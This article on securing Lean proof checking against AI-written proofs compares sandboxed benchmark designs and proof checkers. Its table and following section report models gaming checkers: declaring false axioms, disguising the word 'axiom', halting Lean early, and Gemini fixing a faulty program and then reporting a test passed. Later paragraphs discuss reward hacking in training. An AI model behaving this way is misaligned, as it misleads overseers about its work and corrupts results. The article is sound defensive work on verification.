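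How much protection an AI-written proof needs depends on what the mathematician is defending against. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) asked how the Lean community should respond when amateurs and AI systems claim to have proved well-known conjectures. Timothy Chow replied that adversaries can be very different. A government that wants to pass off a new cipher as provably secure has almost unlimited resources. An AI model may have no bad intentions but be good at smooth talk and at exploiting subtle bugs. Some people refuse to admit a mistake. Chow advised others to state which adversary they had in mind, because defending against all of them is rarely realistic.

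Rute thought that AI systems had rarely exploited Lean's quirks so far, and worried that he was giving the subject too much attention. In the discussion about Comparator that same week, he said he thought current AI could not carry out the attack in which a solution rewrites its challenge. He also found Comparator burdensome to install because it needed Linux and the Go programming language, which nothing else in the Lean ecosystem did.

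His judgment of what AI could do is out of date. Models have since helped people find kernel bugs and write working exploits for them, which is much harder than changing a text file during a build. Whether models attack checkers when nobody asks them to is a separate question.

### What models have done without being asked

The kernel bugs of 2026 don't answer it, because people were directing the models that found them. The following cases arose while developers were training or testing models to write proofs:

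| Model | Setting | What it did | What catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Published results | Relied on a Lean bug that hid unfinished proofs | Looking for the finished theorem in the compiled file |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover | Training | Stopped Lean before it reached the theorem, declared false axioms, redefined concepts | Comparison with a challenge, and an axiom check |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Patel's tests | Added axioms after the prompt had forbidden them | An axiom check |
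| An AI coding agent | FormalQualBench | Disguised the word `axiom` by joining two fragments | An axiom check |

The FormalQualBench file comes closest to deliberate deception, since there is no reason to disguise a genuine proof that way. The other cases could result from training that rewarded any output that passed the test, as LongCat-Flash-Prover's training did.

Models also swap hard tasks for easier ones when they work outside Lean. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post from early 2026, describes a case in which an early version of Google's Gemini was asked to test a deliberately faulty sorting program. Gemini corrected the program while writing the test, ran the test on the corrected version and reported that the test had passed. In Lean, Comparator would catch a substitution like this if the program were part of the theorem's statement.

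Some uses of forbidden shortcuts are innocent. Boris Alexeev said in the discussion of standards that he had posted proofs with `native_decide` without realising it. The AI company Harmonic used native evaluation in its solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kim Morrison reviewed each use by hand and found them acceptable, though a little alarming because they produced run-time errors.

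There is no documented case of an AI model using code in a Lean proof to damage a computer, steal data or rewrite a challenge, or of one exploiting a bug in Lean's kernel unprompted. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns that models will increasingly exploit soundness bugs but gives no example. A commenter who checks AI-written Lean code by hand for custom elaborators had not seen an attempt either. These are the impressions of a few people, and most AI-written proofs get less scrutiny than the ones these people check.

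The benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) provides better evidence. It gave five models 68 open conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours for each. A model that could get a proof of `False` past the checker could have "solved" all 68. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved three more, for a total of five. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, wrote informal explanations of the five solutions, and they contain real mathematical arguments.

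These models therefore probably had no working exploit that they would use. The scores are weaker evidence about failed attempts, because a rejected attack counts as an unsolved problem, just like a rejected proof.

Training could change this. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* argues that if developers use a weak proof checker as a gate in reinforcement learning, models will learn to get around it, and cites recent sandbox breaches as part of the same pattern. It also warns that a model trained to defeat both Lean's kernel and the developer's monitoring could probably fool many people. No published case goes that far, but the LongCat team saw the first step with a much weaker gate.

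### Four systems in use

People who run benchmarks and courses have to choose a design before they know whether models will attack. The four designs below differ mainly in what they let the submitter access or change.

Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, tested models on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Each model has a command line in a computer environment with its own copy of Lean, so it could alter Lean, Mathlib or the statement of the conjecture. Every attempt uses three Docker containers, none with network access:

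1. The model works in the agent container. Only its Lean source code leaves, so tampering with the tools there achieves nothing.
2. The compile container has a clean copy of Lean and turns the source into an .olean file. Any code in the proof runs here.
3. The scorer container compiles a trusted copy of the conjecture and runs *SafeVerify* on the two compiled files.

This keeps the author's metaprograms from affecting the verdict. However, *SafeVerify* still loads the submitted .olean file, so an attacker might be able to take over the scorer with a deliberately corrupted file. The attacker could then award the model a point but could not send anything over a network.

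*FrontierMath Erdős* needs only two containers because it uses Comparator, which has its own sandbox. The model again works in one container and submits only source code. Comparator runs in the other, with a clean copy of Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom list six kinds of attack that this design should stop, from altered definitions to code that runs during compilation. They say people still have to trust Lean's kernel, Comparator and the sandbox.

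Strangers can submit proofs to lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, which accepts any correct proof that passes Comparator, even if it is unreadable. According to lean-eval's security document, submitters control one file and one folder. Every run takes the challenge, the Lake configuration, the Lean version and Comparator's settings from a clean copy. lean-eval also generates the solution file, which restates the theorem and proves it in one line by referring to the submitter's version, so the submitter never edits the file that Comparator compares with the challenge.

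lean-eval also enforces its rule that every outside tool must stay fixed to an exact commit. A script blocks any change to the automated jobs that refers to a tool by a movable name, such as a branch or a loose version tag. To update landrun, Comparator or the export program, maintainers have to change two repositories together and repeat the sandbox tests. According to the project's page on Lean's package index, *lean eval*, the sandbox and scoring checks run on four Lean configurations.

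These rules guard against the maintainers' own mistakes as well as attacks. In April 2026, a change to lean-eval broke the rule that the preparation step, which runs outside the sandbox, must not build anything the submitter controls. The maintainers reversed the change in May. Without the written rule, a reviewer could easily have mistaken it for routine maintenance.

The *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder* marks homework on Gradescope, a website used by many universities. An instructor writes the theorem statements, and students submit a single file with the proofs. The autograder uses Comparator to check the proofs, with landrun as the sandbox. For development on a machine without landrun, instructors can use a stand-in script that provides no sandbox. The documentation warns against using that script on untrusted submissions, which presumably include any real homework.

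| Threat | *OEIS Open* | *FrontierMath Erdős* | lean-eval | Gradescope autograder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that attacks the machine | Containers without a network | Containers without a network, plus Landlock | landrun, with secrets kept out | landrun |
| Altered statement or definition | *SafeVerify* | Comparator | Comparator | Comparator |
| Corrupted .olean file | Could affect the score | Export as text | Export as text | Export as text |
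| Kernel bug | One kernel | One kernel | One kernel | One kernel |
| Statement that doesn't match the problem | Existing statements, not checked again | Bloom chose or reviewed the statements | Review of each new problem | Instructor writes it |

All four rely on a single kernel, so someone could have used the Collatz bug to get false credit on any of them before Lean's developers fixed it. lean-eval's security document lists the single kernel as a known weakness. In spring 2026, the maintainers were waiting for a fix to nanoda's text handling before enabling nanoda.

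### When two checkers disagreed

Adamczewski scored *OEIS Open* with *SafeVerify*, then checked all of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions again with Comparator. *SafeVerify* had accepted solutions to 147 conjectures. Comparator rejected the solutions to five of these because the conjectures' Lean statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that *SafeVerify* had rejected only because it ran out of time or memory. These changes lowered the total to 144 and the score from 30% to 29%.

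Neither kind of disagreement involved cheating. The checkers agreed on 142 solutions, which suggests that *SafeVerify* was good enough for this model on this task, but not that it would be good enough for a model that had learned to corrupt .olean files. Adamczewski plans to use Comparator in future versions and has published the rejected submissions as well as the accepted ones, so others can search them for attempted exploits.

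### Two proofs of more than ten million lines

For the largest AI-written proofs of 2026, it was unclear whether full checking would be practical. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, adds that dozens of agents did this work. An early version of Claude Fable 5.2 later reproduced the proof with a team of 1,000 agents, a shared database and several layers of safety controls. Because the agents compile Lean throughout such a project, unreviewed code runs for days before there is a finished proof to check. The machines where the agents work therefore need isolation as much as the machine that runs the final check.

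Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, who was leading a five-year project to formalise the same theorem, to examine the result. He put the code in a sandbox because, as he wrote on the Xena blog, AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files. His computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, even on that machine, and that it passed Comparator.

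The company whose proof Buzzard was checking also provided the machine. This hardly matters for Fermat's Last Theorem, because number theorists already accepted the theorem and anyone with enough hardware can recheck the proof. It would be a serious weakness for a disputed result or a large prize, because whoever controls the machine can control what the check reports.

Independent checks mattered much more for the Riemann hypothesis. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released the Lean code with a four-page note and no paper, so mathematicians had no written argument to compare it with. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported that dozens of people compiled the library and all obtained the same export file. An attacker would have had to tamper with all of their machines in the same way, or hide the flaw in the proof itself.

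Sutherland published that export, so others could check the proof without building the library or running any of its code. Unpacked, it takes up 61.6 GB. His figures show how much the cost varies between checkers:

| Check on the exported proof | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| con-leche | 3 minutes 15 seconds | 64 threads, about 50 GB of memory |
| nanoda | 27 minutes 42 seconds | 80 threads |
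| `lake comparator` | Still running that evening | About 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk space |

`lake comparator` is slow because Lean's official kernel checks exports on a single thread. Someone with access to a large university server could run either of the other checks in minutes.

Sutherland used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run the checks on a proof that Claude had helped to find. He also published the logs, file hashes and commands, and other people ran their own checks. Readers therefore don't have to rely on his page alone, where a single result misreported by the agent could mislead them all.

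The manual advises using the strictest setting, `--paranoid`, but that setting would not have accepted this correct proof. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 gave no verdict because the proof contained a type they didn't support. The bundled lean4lean couldn't read the core library of Lean 4.33, which the proof used. Sutherland instead gave Comparator a list of the checkers that could process the file, and ran a newer con-leche separately. lean4lean also hit its step limit on five modules, but accepted them when he raised the limit.

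### What full checking costs

Setting up the tools has become much easier. In January 2026, Kim Morrison began publishing versions of Comparator and its export program to match each Lean release. Comparator officially launched in June, according to Lean's news page. At that point, anyone who wanted a second check with nanoda still had to compile nanoda with Rust, according to Reservoir. Now that Comparator comes with Lean, the main inconvenience for individuals is needing a virtual machine or a remote server on macOS or Windows.

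Checking a proof costs little compared with finding one, so a benchmark saves almost no money by skipping the check. The models in *OEIS Open* cost an average of $6 to $10 per solved conjecture. *FrontierMath Erdős* cost roughly $20,000 for the main run and more than $220,000 with all the additional attempts. Comparator checked Böving's example in 20 seconds on one processor core.

Training is different because it produces so many candidate proofs. At 20 seconds each, 1,000 proofs would take about five and a half hours on one core, or three and a half minutes on 96. A training run repeats this at every step, so developers have reason to want a faster method.

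Strict checks also reject some legitimate proofs. A few of Seed-Prover's theorems failed the comparison with the original because a standard line at the top of the file had changed how Lean read the statement. Thomas Zhu's team checked these by hand and found no cheating. Most such failures are easy to fix by raising a limit, using a newer checker or copying the challenge's header exactly, so the operator has to check why a proof failed before calling it wrong.

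None of this protection helps if the theorem is misstated in Lean. Alexeev considered misstated theorems the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat. According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code that OpenAI released in October 2026 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code did. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

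Reading the statement can take a lot of work. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. In his view, the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since a mistake in the list would probably have made the theorem false. This argument works only if the proof is genuine, which is another reason to run the full check.

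### Choosing a level of protection

A student who asks a chatbot for help with an exercise can usually rely on the blue check marks, `#print axioms` and a careful look at the statement. These checks would expose most of the cheating models are known to have tried. The student should also skim the file for commands that run programs, since the file will run on their laptop. A coding agent that can already run commands on the laptop doesn't need Lean to do damage, so it makes more sense to put the whole agent in a container than to sandbox Lean alone.

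The instructor who marks the homework is at greater risk, because a single machine runs everyone's files. The Gradescope autograder is a sensible choice for exercises with a fixed statement, but it would not help with projects in which students choose their own theorems. For those, an instructor in Buzzard's position in 2022 could build each project in a disposable virtual machine, run `lake check` on it, and then read the main statements.

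*FrontierMath Erdős* is a good model for a benchmark. The AI system should work in one container and submit only source code, which Comparator should check in another. Neither container should have network access. The operator should add at least one independent kernel, keep both kernels up to date, and have an expert review the statements. If scores rise suddenly, someone should read a few of the proofs before the result is published.

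A training run needs the strictest check that is practical, because a successful cheat changes the model as well as the score. Every proof should run in a container without network access, and the reward should depend on an axiom check and a comparison with the original statement. Developers can save time by replaying only the new declarations against a trusted copy of Mathlib. They can then run Comparator with several kernels on a random sample of proofs, and on every proof from any training step where the success rate jumps. If they find a cheat, they can return to an earlier version of the model, as the LongCat team did.

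Proofs submitted for prize money need every available protection, because people as well as models may try to cheat. When someone proposed automatic payments for Lean proofs in 2024, Mario Carneiro objected that Lean was not designed for this and that rewards would encourage people to find and use exploits. Niels Voss replied that this might not be a bad thing, since the exploits would become known. To avoid paying prizes for exploits, an organiser should publish an expert-reviewed challenge before the competition starts. They should build each solution in a disposable virtual machine, then check the exported proof on their own hardware with every kernel that supports it.

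The organiser should also wait a month, then run updated checkers before paying. If the Collatz disproof had been a prize entry, an organiser who waited a month would not yet have paid when the fix came out.
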